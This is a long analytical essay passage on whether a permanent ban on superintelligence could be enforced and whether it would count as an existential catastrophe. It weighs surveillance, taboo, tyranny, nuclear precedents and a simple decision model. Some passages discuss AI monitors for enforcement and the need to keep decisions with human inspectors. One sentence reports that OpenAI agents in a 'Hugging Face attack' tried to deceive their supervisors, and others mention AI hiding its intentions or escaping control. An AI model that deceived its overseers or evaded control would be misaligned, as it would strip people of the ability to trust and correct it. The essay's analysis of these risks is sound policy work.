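Thirty-two H100s would fit in a closet and use about as much electricity as a few houses with the heating on. Thirty-two million old desktops would use as much as three large nuclear reactors produce, so an inspector could find them from electricity records. A society that went back to the computers of 2000 could therefore enforce its ban with technology from that year.

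If the world went back to older chips, people would lose existing AI models and smartphones as they know them, and scientists would lose much of their ability to simulate climate, proteins and engines. The old desktops are a million times slower, but if the computation AI needs kept falling threefold a year, better methods would make up the difference in about 13 years. Methods would presumably improve more slowly on such machines, as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Older chips would therefore make enforcement easier, but governments would still need to restrict research.

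### Conviction instead of surveillance

A strong enough taboo might replace inspectors, as it does in *Dune*, but the historian Michael Bess is doubtful. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), he wants humanity to refrain from building strong AI until someone shows that it is stable and obedient. However, he warns that it would give its makers immense power, and that history gives little reason to count on everyone holding back.

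If a technology lets a single person devastate civilization, Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the people who would use it to change their minds might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many willing people there would have to be for a disaster to happen. Suppose it could be any number from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. That range covers six tenfold steps, and halving the number of willing people moves it by only 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which lowers the risk by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 percentage points. If the range covered three steps, the risk would fall by 10 points.

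The calculation is less discouraging while only a few governments and companies can build a superintelligence. Winning over one of three possible builders would matter a great deal, and Bostrom notes that an arms race would be much less alarming if the rivals were on terms like those between Finland and Sweden. A taboo could be most valuable early on, among officials, executives and a few thousand researchers.

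Maintaining a taboo decently for centuries would be harder. Parents and schools in every country would have to pass it on, even to children who found the forbidden subject fascinating. If too many of them grew up unconvinced, the authorities would be tempted to punish doubt or restrict what people could read. A taboo that people already share may take very little effort to keep, but creating one on purpose and making sure it never weakens could take as much coercion as surveillance does.

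### Would narrow AI stay narrow?

An obvious compromise between human inspectors and a superhuman Nanny is to enforce the ban with narrow AI. Software could search satellite images for hidden data centers, compare customs records with chip registers and flag unusual electricity use. None of these tasks requires a program that can do anything else, and a program that finds cooling towers in photographs could become very good at it without coming any closer to superintelligence.

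Restricting research is different because a monitor has to understand the work about as well as the people doing it. Otherwise the monitor can't tell whether a chemistry project is secretly about training methods, or whether a new piece of mathematics would reduce the computing power needed for training. Human reviewers could do this for a few hundred projects. To review the millions of papers and programs that people write each year, an agency would want AI with roughly the abilities of a good AI researcher, and that AI could also do the forbidden research.

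The agency would also keep wanting a better AI monitor, because cheaters would learn to hide their work from the current one. Governments already exempt their own security services from some other laws, and an agency protecting the world from extinction would have an unusually strong case for an exemption. After several decades, the agency enforcing the ban might have the most capable AI on Earth.

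One way to avoid this would be to pick an existing model and never improve it. People would learn its weaknesses over time, but if the ban worked, cheaters wouldn't have anything better. This is probably the most promising compromise, although it depends on people trusting the model they chose. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack tried to deceive their supervisors, and an enforcement agency would give similar systems access to every registered data center. The agency could limit the damage by letting the model raise alarms but leaving every decision to human inspectors.

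So the third premise is true of only some kinds of enforcement. Enforcers can track hardware with narrow tools indefinitely, but they would need more general ones to track ideas, at least on a large scale. Once the hardware is cheap, a ban depends on tracking ideas.

### "Frightening dystopia"

The political objection is older than any of these technical ones. The philosopher Max More made it in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), within weeks of Bill Joy's call for relinquishment. The essay came from the Extropy Institute, which More had helped to found and which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He thought voluntary relinquishment was a fantasy, because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. Forcing them to, he wrote, would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He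 promised to argue separately that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still not work.

More's main evidence was nuclear weapons, which had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He also thought that a partial ban would be worse than none, since only responsible people would obey it. He preferred that open societies develop the technologies quickly and use them to build defenses. That makes sense for a disease that a vaccine can stop, but with superintelligence it assumes that the open societies could control what they built.

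Later that year, Ray Kurzweil (2000) took a more moderate position in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and thought the two of them differed only about how broad relinquishment should be. He argued that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology was impractical because it came from many separate projects, as part of a trend toward smaller parts in every industry. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

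Kurzweil instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular dangerous designs and allows the rest of the field. One guideline he liked would forbid tiny machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. In another design, each machine would have to get its copying instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. A ban on superintelligence that permitted medical AI and chatbots would be closer to fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's proposal, so Kurzweil's argument against broad bans is a weaker objection to the current bills than it first appears.

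Even Kurzweil didn't think fine-grained relinquishment would be enough alone. He also wanted regulators, technical defenses and "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations", and he noted that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick out words in telephone calls. Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce fine-grained rules without a Nanny, because regulators are slow and dangerous projects keep getting cheaper. A world that goes ahead with powerful technology may also need a great deal of surveillance, so a critic who objects to a ban on political grounds has to show that it would need more surveillance than the alternatives.

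A more recent objection is that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković replies to Bostrom with an example from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young Chinese astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and years later, disgusted with humanity, invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization, so expanding police powers could create more of them even if the police meant well.

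A character in a novel is weak evidence, though the mechanism is believable, and Ćirković presents his ideas more as an addition to Bostrom's policies than as a refutation of them. Surveillance would backfire only if it created new offenders faster than it improved the odds of catching them. If better monitoring raised the share of projects that police stop from 90 to 99 percent, a tenth as many would succeed, so attempts would have to rise more than tenfold before people were worse off. Harsh policing might radicalize enough people to cause such a rise in a place where very few had wanted to build anything before.

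Ćirković also suggests mapping future technologies. He compares Bostrom, who is pessimistic about relinquishment, to a driver who despairs of fixing a car because it has tens of thousands of parts. A mechanic can fix it because he knows roughly what each group of parts does. If researchers had a similar map of technology, they could see which lines of work led to danger, and governments could restrict those few and watch everyone else less. The map would be as useful to anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence as to an enforcement agency, so the agency would probably have to keep parts of it secret.

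### Could the enforcer become a permanent tyranny?

The most serious political risk comes from the organization at the top. Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently bad ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the rulers would never let anyone try a better alternative. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making power at the highest level a "singleton". He argues that a singleton needn't be legitimate to prevent a catastrophe, and that one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough.

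Bostrom thinks a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while a new threat might leave only days to respond, so governments might build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took office.

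Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate, and using software that shows officials only the information they need, with names and faces removed. These safeguards would help against a single corrupt official, but much less if the same faction gained control of all the bodies, which is more likely over five centuries than over five years.

Tyrannies have usually ended when the ruler died and his heirs fought, a foreign power defeated the regime, or its own people and soldiers turned against it. A single world enforcer would have no foreign rivals, and constant surveillance would make a revolt very hard to organize. But the ruler would still die, and without advanced AI he would still depend on thousands of human officers who might change their minds. The ban would deny a tyrant the same tools for locking in a regime that it denies its founders,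 so a tyranny that obeyed the ban would probably be less durable than one armed with superintelligence.

A tyrant who enforced the ban might not obey it. The enforcers would be better placed than anyone else to break it, because they would know where the chips were and which research was dangerous, and no other organization could inspect them. They would also have a strong motive, since an advanced AI could keep them in power for good. The ban could therefore end with the enforcers building a superintelligence for themselves, which would combine the two outcomes its supporters most want to avoid, tyranny and superintelligence.

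Dividing the job reduces this danger. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each check the other, and neither could quietly take over the whole system. But a dispute between them could end the ban. A single enforcer would make such a collapse less likely and tyranny more likely. How people weigh those two risks depends heavily on how likely they think a superintelligence would be to kill everyone, because a tyranny that might someday end is better than certain extinction but not obviously better than a moderate chance of it.

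### The nuclear and chemical precedent

Supporters of a ban have a good reply to warnings about neck cameras and world tyranny. Governments have controlled nuclear material for more than half a century without turning their countries into police states. Japan has accepted international inspection of its large nuclear industry since the 1970s and has remained a democracy. Most people in the countries that chemical weapons inspectors visited never met one. Inspectors' tools are powerful but narrow. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on swabs from Iranian sites, and Iran took years to answer the questions that followed.

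The reply is convincing about the early decades of a ban. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make and come from a few places. Inspectors who count them would learn some of the data center owners' trade secrets but would intrude on almost nobody else, and the inspections would cost a tiny fraction of what the panopticon would. The nuclear example is enough to refute the claim that a ban would require totalitarian surveillance from the first day.

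It is much less convincing about later centuries. Nuclear controls have been bearable partly because enriching uranium stayed hard, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They have also been imperfect, since nine countries have the bomb. Chemical weapons are easier to make, and in 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released homemade sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Terrible as that attack was, a free society could survive it and keep its freedoms. If one secret superintelligence could escape control and harm everyone, governments would have far less reason to tolerate a comparable failure of enforcement, and they might adopt the intrusive policing that they never needed against chemical weapons.

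Nuclear inspectors look for materials, which leave traces, and hardly anyone polices what physicists think. Copying a file of model weights leaves no physical residue for inspectors to find. If training a superintelligence ever needed only a few ordinary chips, inspectors couldn't rely on the methods that have kept nuclear controls compatible with a free society. Governments would have to restrict everyone to much older hardware, watch people far more closely, or let the ban lapse.

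## Would a permanent ban be an existential catastrophe?

If a ban held and nobody ever built a superintelligence, some philosophers would call that outcome an existential catastrophe. The term covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. People living under a successful ban would have survived, perhaps in comfort, so only the second part of the definition could apply.

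### The definitions

The term "existential risk" dates from 2002, when Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, meaning a society of people with far greater abilities and much longer lives. "Shrieks" and "whimpers" are posthuman worlds that turn out badly.

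One cause Bostrom listed for a crunch closely resembles a permanent ban. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and stop technological progress, and its government might then use surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. His example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers suppress scientific research because discoveries threaten stability. He added that a static society could block progress without a world government, and that progress had stood still in many places for long periods. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang.

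In his 2013 paper, Bostrom reworded the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the crunch with permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In one form of stagnation, plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity, though perhaps somewhat above the present level.

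By the 2002 definition, a civilization that banned thinking machines could still avoid a crunch if it greatly extended human lives and abilities. The 2013 standard is harder to meet under a ban, because it requires a mature civilization to be able to make artificial superintelligent minds quickly, even if it chooses not to.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition isn't tied to any level of technology. Losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a permanent dystopia in which civilization survives "with little or no value".

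Ord distinguishes dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Ord counts a world that willingly gives up all further technological progress as a desired dystopia, because it could never protect itself from natural disasters and one would eventually destroy it.

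That might take a very long time. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and at that rate humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost 700,000 years. His reason also applies much better to a halt in all technology than to a ban on superintelligence. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, without superhuman AI. A civilization that banned only superintelligence could keep improving its telescopes and rockets.

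Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation, two of his types of existential catastrophe, by what happens, without requiring that the result be bad overall. He also allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. So someone could agree that a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe in his sense and still support it.

### The argument that a ban qualifies

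The usual argument depends on how much life the future could hold. Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 hundred-year lives. If people settled other star systems, he estimates at least 10^34 years of human life. If most minds ran on computers, he estimates at least 10^54 years of experience, equivalent to about 10^52 ordinary lives.

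A civilization without superhuman AI might never build software minds or reach the stars. If it stayed on Earth, it would produce about one in 10^36 of the future lives in Bostrom's largest estimate. If those lives would be good, and each counts as much as a life today, a ban that nobody could ever lift would cause a permanent and drastic loss. For this reason, Bostrom considers permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction.

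People who give no weight to software minds can reach a similar conclusion from history. *The Precipice a risky review by a non-EA*, a review of Ord's book, illustrates permanent stagnation with a humanity that remained hunter-gatherers. If a council 12,000 years ago had permanently banned farming, people might have lived decent lives, but they would have had no writing, antibiotics or orchestras, and could not have described what they were missing. People today may be equally unable to imagine what superintelligence would bring.

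The comparison with farming is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present world can't lack anything important. It is less helpful for deciding whether to lift a ban, because there was never a risk that farming would replace the farmers. The benefits of farming also took a long time to arrive. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, so a forager who opposed farming might have been right that his grandchildren would be better off without it.

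Bostrom also argues that humanity can't stay where it is. He compares the present to a rocket in midair. The crew could save fuel by barely hovering, but the rocket would crash when the fuel ran out, so they should burn more and get into space. The analogy assumes that staying put carries a risk that builds up over time. The risk from natural disasters is too low to add up to much for hundreds of thousands of years, but the risk from dangerous inventions other than AI might add up sooner, and so might the risk that the ban fails.

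### Could later generations change their minds?

A ban could last a very long time without being permanent. In discussing the collapse of civilization, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how long a loss lasts from whether people can recover from it. Societies might lack essential capacities for centuries and still be able to rebuild them. Likewise, if people could repeal a ban after 3,000 years and build a superintelligence soon afterward, the ban would have delayed part of humanity's potential without destroying it.

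Lock-in destroys the potential, but a society that refrains from building superintelligence and could still change its mind keeps all the potential it started with.

Bostrom's 2013 paper is somewhat inconsistent about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Its main definition refers to the destruction of humanity's potential, but a later restatement refers to humanity's "permanent and drastic failure" to realize that potential. A gifted pianist who never performs has failed to realize her potential, but she still has it. Losing a hand would destroy it. Under a ban that every generation freely renewed, humanity would be like the pianist who never performs. This would be a catastrophe by the restatement and by Bostrom's description of permanent stagnation, but not by the main definition.

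The main definition, which requires lock-in, is the better guide. If failing to use the potential were enough, nobody could say whether a freely renewed ban was a catastrophe until the last generation had made its choice. With lock-in, people could at least identify and try to prevent a particular change, such as the destruction of the last copies of the research or the abolition of the legislature that could repeal the ban.

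*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Similarly, anyone who predicts a permanent loss from a ban must explain why nobody would ever break or repeal it. Critics who expect a ban to fail within a few centuries can still object that it would be useless or oppressive, but they can't also claim that it would probably deprive humanity of its future.

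Bostrom's remarks on uncertainty also support a ban that people can lift. He thinks people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should keep their options open while they improve their judgment. He adds that the fastest route to a good future may not be the best one. Both a locked-in ban and a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would close off options.

### How much would be out of reach?

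No agreed threshold separates a drastic loss from an ordinary one. Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk* that existing definitions don't specify how severe the destruction of potential has to be. Bostrom comes closest to setting a threshold in his account of a "dismally" flawed future, which realizes only a small part of the value it could have had. By that standard, a ban that left half of the potential value within reach would probably not cause a drastic loss.

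If a ban only delays discoveries, they are still made eventually. Suppose superhuman AI could do in 100 years what human scientists would do in 100,000. The delay would be enormous for anyone waiting for a cure, but it is one ten-thousandth of the billion years that Earth may remain habitable. On Bostrom's timescale, even a delay of several million years is brief, because a civilization spreading through space would need billions of years to reach 1 percent of the resources it could eventually use. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it out of reach each year, so a 10,000-year delay would put about two parts in a million out of reach.

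The loss is therefore drastic only if humans could never do some very valuable things. Nobody knows what those might be. Human scientists, helped by narrow AI and perhaps by enhancement, might eventually work out nearly everything that matters, or they might meet problems as far beyond them as algebra is beyond a dog. Travel to other stars looks possible without superhuman AI, though a ship moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest one.

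Software minds are the clearest example of what a ban would rule out, because a strict ban would probably have to cover uploads too. By Bostrom's lower estimates, a human civilization spread across the stars would hold about 10^32 lives, or 10^52 if most minds were software. Anyone who thinks software minds matter as much as people, and that more happy lives are always better, must conclude that the ban would give up nearly all of the future's potential value, though someone who counts only biological people might conclude that it would give up very little.

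| What later people can do | Lives, on Bostrom's lower estimates |
|---|---|
| Stay on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 |
| Settle other star systems as biological humans | 10^32 |
| Settle them mostly as software minds | 10^52 |

Human enhancement could matter as much as space travel. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". A ban on both AI and enhancement would be much closer to what he calls a crunch than a ban on AI alone.

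The longer a ban lasts, the more drastic it is likely to be. To keep superintelligence banned for many thousands of years, governments would probably have to restrict enhancement, computing and brain science as well, and each restriction would put more of humanity's potential out of reach.

### Whose idea of a good future?

Humanity's potential includes terrible futures as well as good ones, and a ban on superintelligence would rule out some of both. A critic who says the ban would destroy humanity's potential has to mean its potential for good futures, and so has to say what makes a future good.

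Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars of existential risk have usually answered this question with what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they say combines three beliefs. Transhumanism values moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who wouldn't otherwise exist. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, people must choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

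Cremer and Kemp's best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both that world and near-term extinction in a nuclear war are existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think many people would probably find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. The example is a fair test, though a billion years of safety may be unrealistic for a society whose technology hardly advances, because such a world would meet the definition even if its safety were guaranteed.

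Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that few people hold the beliefs behind the approach. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey covers only members of one association, so it is weak evidence about how many other people would accept its ideas. Cremer and Kemp also acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct. Their evidence is a good reason not to base public policy on the definition alone, but it doesn't show that the billion-year world would be a success.

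Ord's definition looks more neutral because it leaves humanity's potential open. He would first make humanity safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity should aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell what threatens their potential before they know what it is. For example, a permanent ban would fulfill humanity's potential if people concluded from the Long Reflection that humans should remain the most intelligent beings on Earth, but destroy it if they concluded the opposite. Until they reach a conclusion, Ord's definition gives them a reason to keep the ban reversible but no way to decide whether they should ever reverse it.

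The EA Forum's entry on dystopia describes a hypothetical world in which everyone permanently enjoys the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. On classical utilitarianism, this could count as a dystopia, because a world designed to produce as much happiness as possible would contain enormously more of it.

On some other views, a lasting human world is the goal. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, according to Stamm (2019), wanted people to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life on earth". A ban that kept human life going for a million years would meet that standard almost perfectly, provided that life under it remained genuinely human, which would exclude a regime that controlled people's minds. Jonas also advised people to assume the worst when deciding whether to use a technology, and that advice would support a ban on superintelligence.

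Conservatives can defend a permanent ban without arguing that superhuman AI is dangerous. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. A parent wouldn't exchange a child for a more talented one. If humanity deserves that kind of attachment, a future with more and happier minds is not automatically an improvement. But this reason can be outweighed, so someone could accept it and still find Bostrom's numbers too large to ignore.

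Many religious believers also reject the idea that humanity's purpose is to develop technology. Reviewing *The Precipice* in the *Church Times*, Atkinson (2020) called Ord's vision materialistic. If the highest human good is a right relationship with God, as most Christians believe, people can attain it fully without advanced technology, and a ban on superintelligence would not prevent that. Other believers might see invention as part of a duty to heal the sick, but they could regret a ban without considering it an existential catastrophe.

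Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams in support of preventing existential catastrophe, but Adams can also be read as supporting a ban. He describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for justice, peace and knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom reasonably concludes that extinction would end the project and drastic stagnation would shrink it. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave people free to pursue everything on Adams's list. If machines took over the science and the art, the project might continue without people taking part.

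Another objection concerns people who would never be born. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Bostrom notes that James Lenman thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon. On views like these, the 10^52 possible lives have no claim to exist, so a ban that prevents them wrongs nobody, and Bostrom's argument loses nearly all its force.

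In 2002 Bostrom considered defining a desirable future as one that includes as many as possible of the people alive now, some of whom might live extremely long lives if superintelligence arrived in time. He concluded that, on this definition, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would be an existential disaster if it came eighty years late, because almost everyone alive today would be dead. He did not endorse the definition.

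Yudkowsky and Soares think an eighty-year halt might well be long enough to make superintelligence safe. On the definition Bostrom considered, their temporary ban would be as catastrophic as a permanent one, because the people alive when it began would miss superintelligence either way. "Existential" seems a strange word for a world in which everyone's grandchildren might live for a thousand years. Still, the example shows that giving no weight to the unborn doesn't automatically favor a ban.

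### Can one generation decide for the rest?

One of the strongest moral objections to a permanent ban is that most people living under it never agreed to it. Project Syndicate's *Science Under Siege* argues that people have no right to declare scientific progress sufficient, because they can't consult future generations. It adds that people today are fortunate that their predecessors couldn't consult them.

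Future generations can't vote on building superintelligence either, and if it went badly, they could not undo it or might never be born. A ban imposes less on them than a machine they can't switch off, but only if each generation can lift the ban.

Thomas Jefferson proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1789. He told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, estimated that most of one generation's adults would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that expiring laws would make government unstable, and that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit.

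Jefferson's rule would require a ban on superintelligence to be renewed 52 times in 1,000 years. If each renewal had a 99 percent chance of passing, the ban would have about a 59 percent chance of lasting the whole period. Over 10,000 years, it would need 526 renewals, and its chance of lasting would fall to about half a percent. The votes would keep the ban legitimate but make it unlikely to last. Madison's worry about instability would be much more serious here, since losing one vote could allow someone to build a machine that no later vote could remove.

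Whether a ban is imposed or is freely and repeatedly chosen affects whether it meets the definitions of existential catastrophe, as well as whether it is fair. As long as people can really decide to end the ban, their potential is intact. The right to vote may not be enough to give them that choice. If schools taught only one side, or if the state hid the reason for the ban as the leaders of dath ilan do, citizens could renew it unanimously for centuries because of how they were raised, without ever having seriously considered ending it. A fair renewal would need people who understood both the danger and what they were giving up, and at least some of them would have to be free to argue for repeal.

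Free choice doesn't guarantee a good result, either. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. He points out that even if everyone agreed on a future, it might be a dismal one that only looked desirable. Ord's desired dystopias involve the same mistake. If everyone living under a ban consents to it, nobody has imposed it on them, but they may still be wrong to want it.

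Identifying the descendants whom a ban would harm is also harder than it looks. A policy that large would change which people met and had children, so within a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it. Someone born in the ban's fifth century with a worthwhile life can't easily claim that the founders made her worse off, since without the ban she would never have been born. But if she has a disease that superintelligence might cure, she can complain about the government of her own day, which could lift the ban but refuses to. This is another reason to care more about whether the living can change the rule than about who first made it.

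### Which bans would count?

Whether a ban is an existential catastrophe depends on what it covers, whether later generations can lift it, and which definition is in use.

| Ban | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence only, and people can lift it | No | No by the main definition, but stagnation if they never reach maturity | No |
| Superintelligence only, locked in | Not if people become posthuman in other ways | Probably | Depends on values |
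| Superintelligence, uploads and enhancement, locked in | Yes | Yes | Depends on values |
| All technological progress, but people can resume it | No | No by the main definition, but stagnation if they never reach maturity | No, unless disaster strikes first |
| All technological progress, locked in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the two uncertain cases in Ord's column count as catastrophes depends on one's values. A total utilitarian who counts software minds would call both bans catastrophes, because they would rule out almost all possible happy lives. Someone who shares Jonas's standard would call neither a catastrophe, as long as the regime left people free enough to lead genuinely human lives. Someone who gives no weight to the unborn would care mainly about the ban's harm to people alive when it began, and lock-in would hardly matter to them.

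The ban in the Sanders-Casar act belongs in the first row. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, and the research and most of the hardware would still exist, so the ban would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's main definitions or Ord's. It would become one only if a later government made repeal impossible, and then only on some views.

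## When would a permanent ban be better than building superintelligence, or than waiting?

Humanity might give up a great deal under a permanent ban, but the ban could still be the best choice if building superintelligence would probably turn out worse. People could also wait and build it later, as most campaigners for a halt want, so anyone arguing for a permanent ban must also show that it is better than waiting.

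### Three choices

This model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A future in which superintelligence goes well is worth 1, one in which it kills everyone is worth 0, and a permanent plateau without it is worth v. If building now kills everyone with probability p and otherwise goes well, it is worth 1 − p on average. A permanent ban is better than building now when v is greater than 1 − p. If p is 0.2, the plateau has to be worth more than 0.8.

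Waiting means adopting a conditional ban. Safety research lowers the chance of failure from p to q, but with probability r nobody ever lifts the ban and the world stays on the plateau, which is worth v. Waiting is worth (1 − r)(1 − q) + rv. It is better than building now if r is below (p − q) / (1 − q − v).

Suppose waiting cuts the risk of failure from 20 percent to 5 percent. If v is 0.01, waiting is better than building now only if the chance of getting stuck is below about 16 percent. If v is 0.5, the limit rises to about 33 percent, because getting stuck is less bad.

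Someone who sets v at 0.01 thinks that nearly everything valuable about the future depends on superintelligence. At 0.5, a future of ordinary human lives is half as good as the best case. Some people would put v above 1 because they want humans to stay in charge even if the machines are perfectly safe, and for them a ban is better at any level of risk. The value of p is a guess about engineering, and q also assumes that safety research works. The model scores failure at 0, which assumes extinction. A failure that left billions of minds suffering would score below 0, making it less attractive to build at any date. The model also leaves out everyone who dies while waiting, and it assumes that the ban holds.

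The chance of getting stuck, r, doesn't affect the choice between waiting and a permanent ban, because a world that gets stuck ends up where the ban would have put it. The ban beats waiting only when v is greater than 1 − q. At q = 0.05, the plateau would have to be worth more than 0.95. In this model, a permanent ban is the best of the three choices only if people value a human world almost as much as a good superintelligent one, or if waiting would leave superintelligence very dangerous.

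In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) modeled how much a delay might improve safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, started from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which humans have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an 18-month rush to systems that outclass top experts. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls to 8 percent because a company puts all its computing power into safety research before it resumes development, and reaches each milestone no more than a year late. If p is 75 percent, q is 8 percent and v is 0.01, waiting is better than building now unless the chance of getting stuck is above about 74 percent. If v is 0.5, waiting is always better, because even the plateau is better than a 25 percent chance of success.

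Gan's result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. At the productivity he inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgments, a company devoting all its computing power to safety would need about 17 months to bring its final model within his monthly limit on risk. If the research were a tenth as productive, the company would need more than 14 years, and if the research achieved nothing, no delay would be long enough.

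### Could a pause last too long?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, warned that a pause on AI might last far longer than its supporters intended. He saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might legislate an indefinite pause, extend a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI. Germany, for example, announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States new nuclear plants are legal, but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

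Barnett thought a pause would naturally be extended. The main fear about advanced AI is that it might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, so he doubted that anyone could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps centuries. Chips and algorithms could also improve during a pause, so ending it might cause a sudden jump in capability, and officials would become more reluctant to end it the longer they waited. People who wanted a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could also take over the campaign.

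He accepted that a pause would give researchers time to work on safety, but he expected each extra year to help less than the one before while the harms grew. People would go without cures and wealth that AI might have brought, and a pause lasting more than a few decades might need a global police state. He feared that such a regime would damage political culture even after it ended, as communist rule still affects how eastern Germans vote. In the worst case, which he didn't find particularly plausible, people would come to think of stagnation as natural, and some other disaster would eventually kill them. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. He preferred licenses and compulsory liability insurance.

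Barnett's 10 to 50 percent would include a pause that ended after 30 years, so it is not an estimate of r. If an indefinite pause had a 30 percent chance of happening, and one in five such pauses never ended, r would be 6 percent. That is well below both limits in the model, so Barnett's warning is a stronger argument against a carelessly designed pause than against pausing at all.

Some readers replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, and that campaigning for one was useful mainly because it could lead to shorter or milder measures. Barnett answered that people shouldn't campaign for something bad on the assumption that they won't get it. Another reader wanted a moratorium that would let safe kinds of AI through as experts approved them, much as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests left laboratory work alone. He thought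 governments couldn't create the power to stop AI development during an emergency, so they had to create it beforehand.

The first reply also points to a tension in Barnett's case. If only a police state could sustain a long pause, and people would resist a police state, most pauses would collapse before they became permanent. That lowers r, but it doesn't make waiting safe, because whoever cheated most successfully during the pause might end up with superintelligence. The risk of failure could then be higher than if careful developers had gone ahead at the start.

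Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) adds a psychological reason why a pause might never end. Officials with the power to approve superintelligence might postpone it each time the date came around, especially if they were healthy enough to wait, much as a swimmer at the edge of cold water keeps deciding to go in a minute later. Rivalry would normally force a decision, so Bostrom worries most about this happening under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

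Whether a pause is likely to become permanent depends on who enforces it. A company that slows down while it is ahead will stop waiting when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban stops development everywhere, so it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. Better enforcement reduces cheating and raises r.

### Ten million years is not forever

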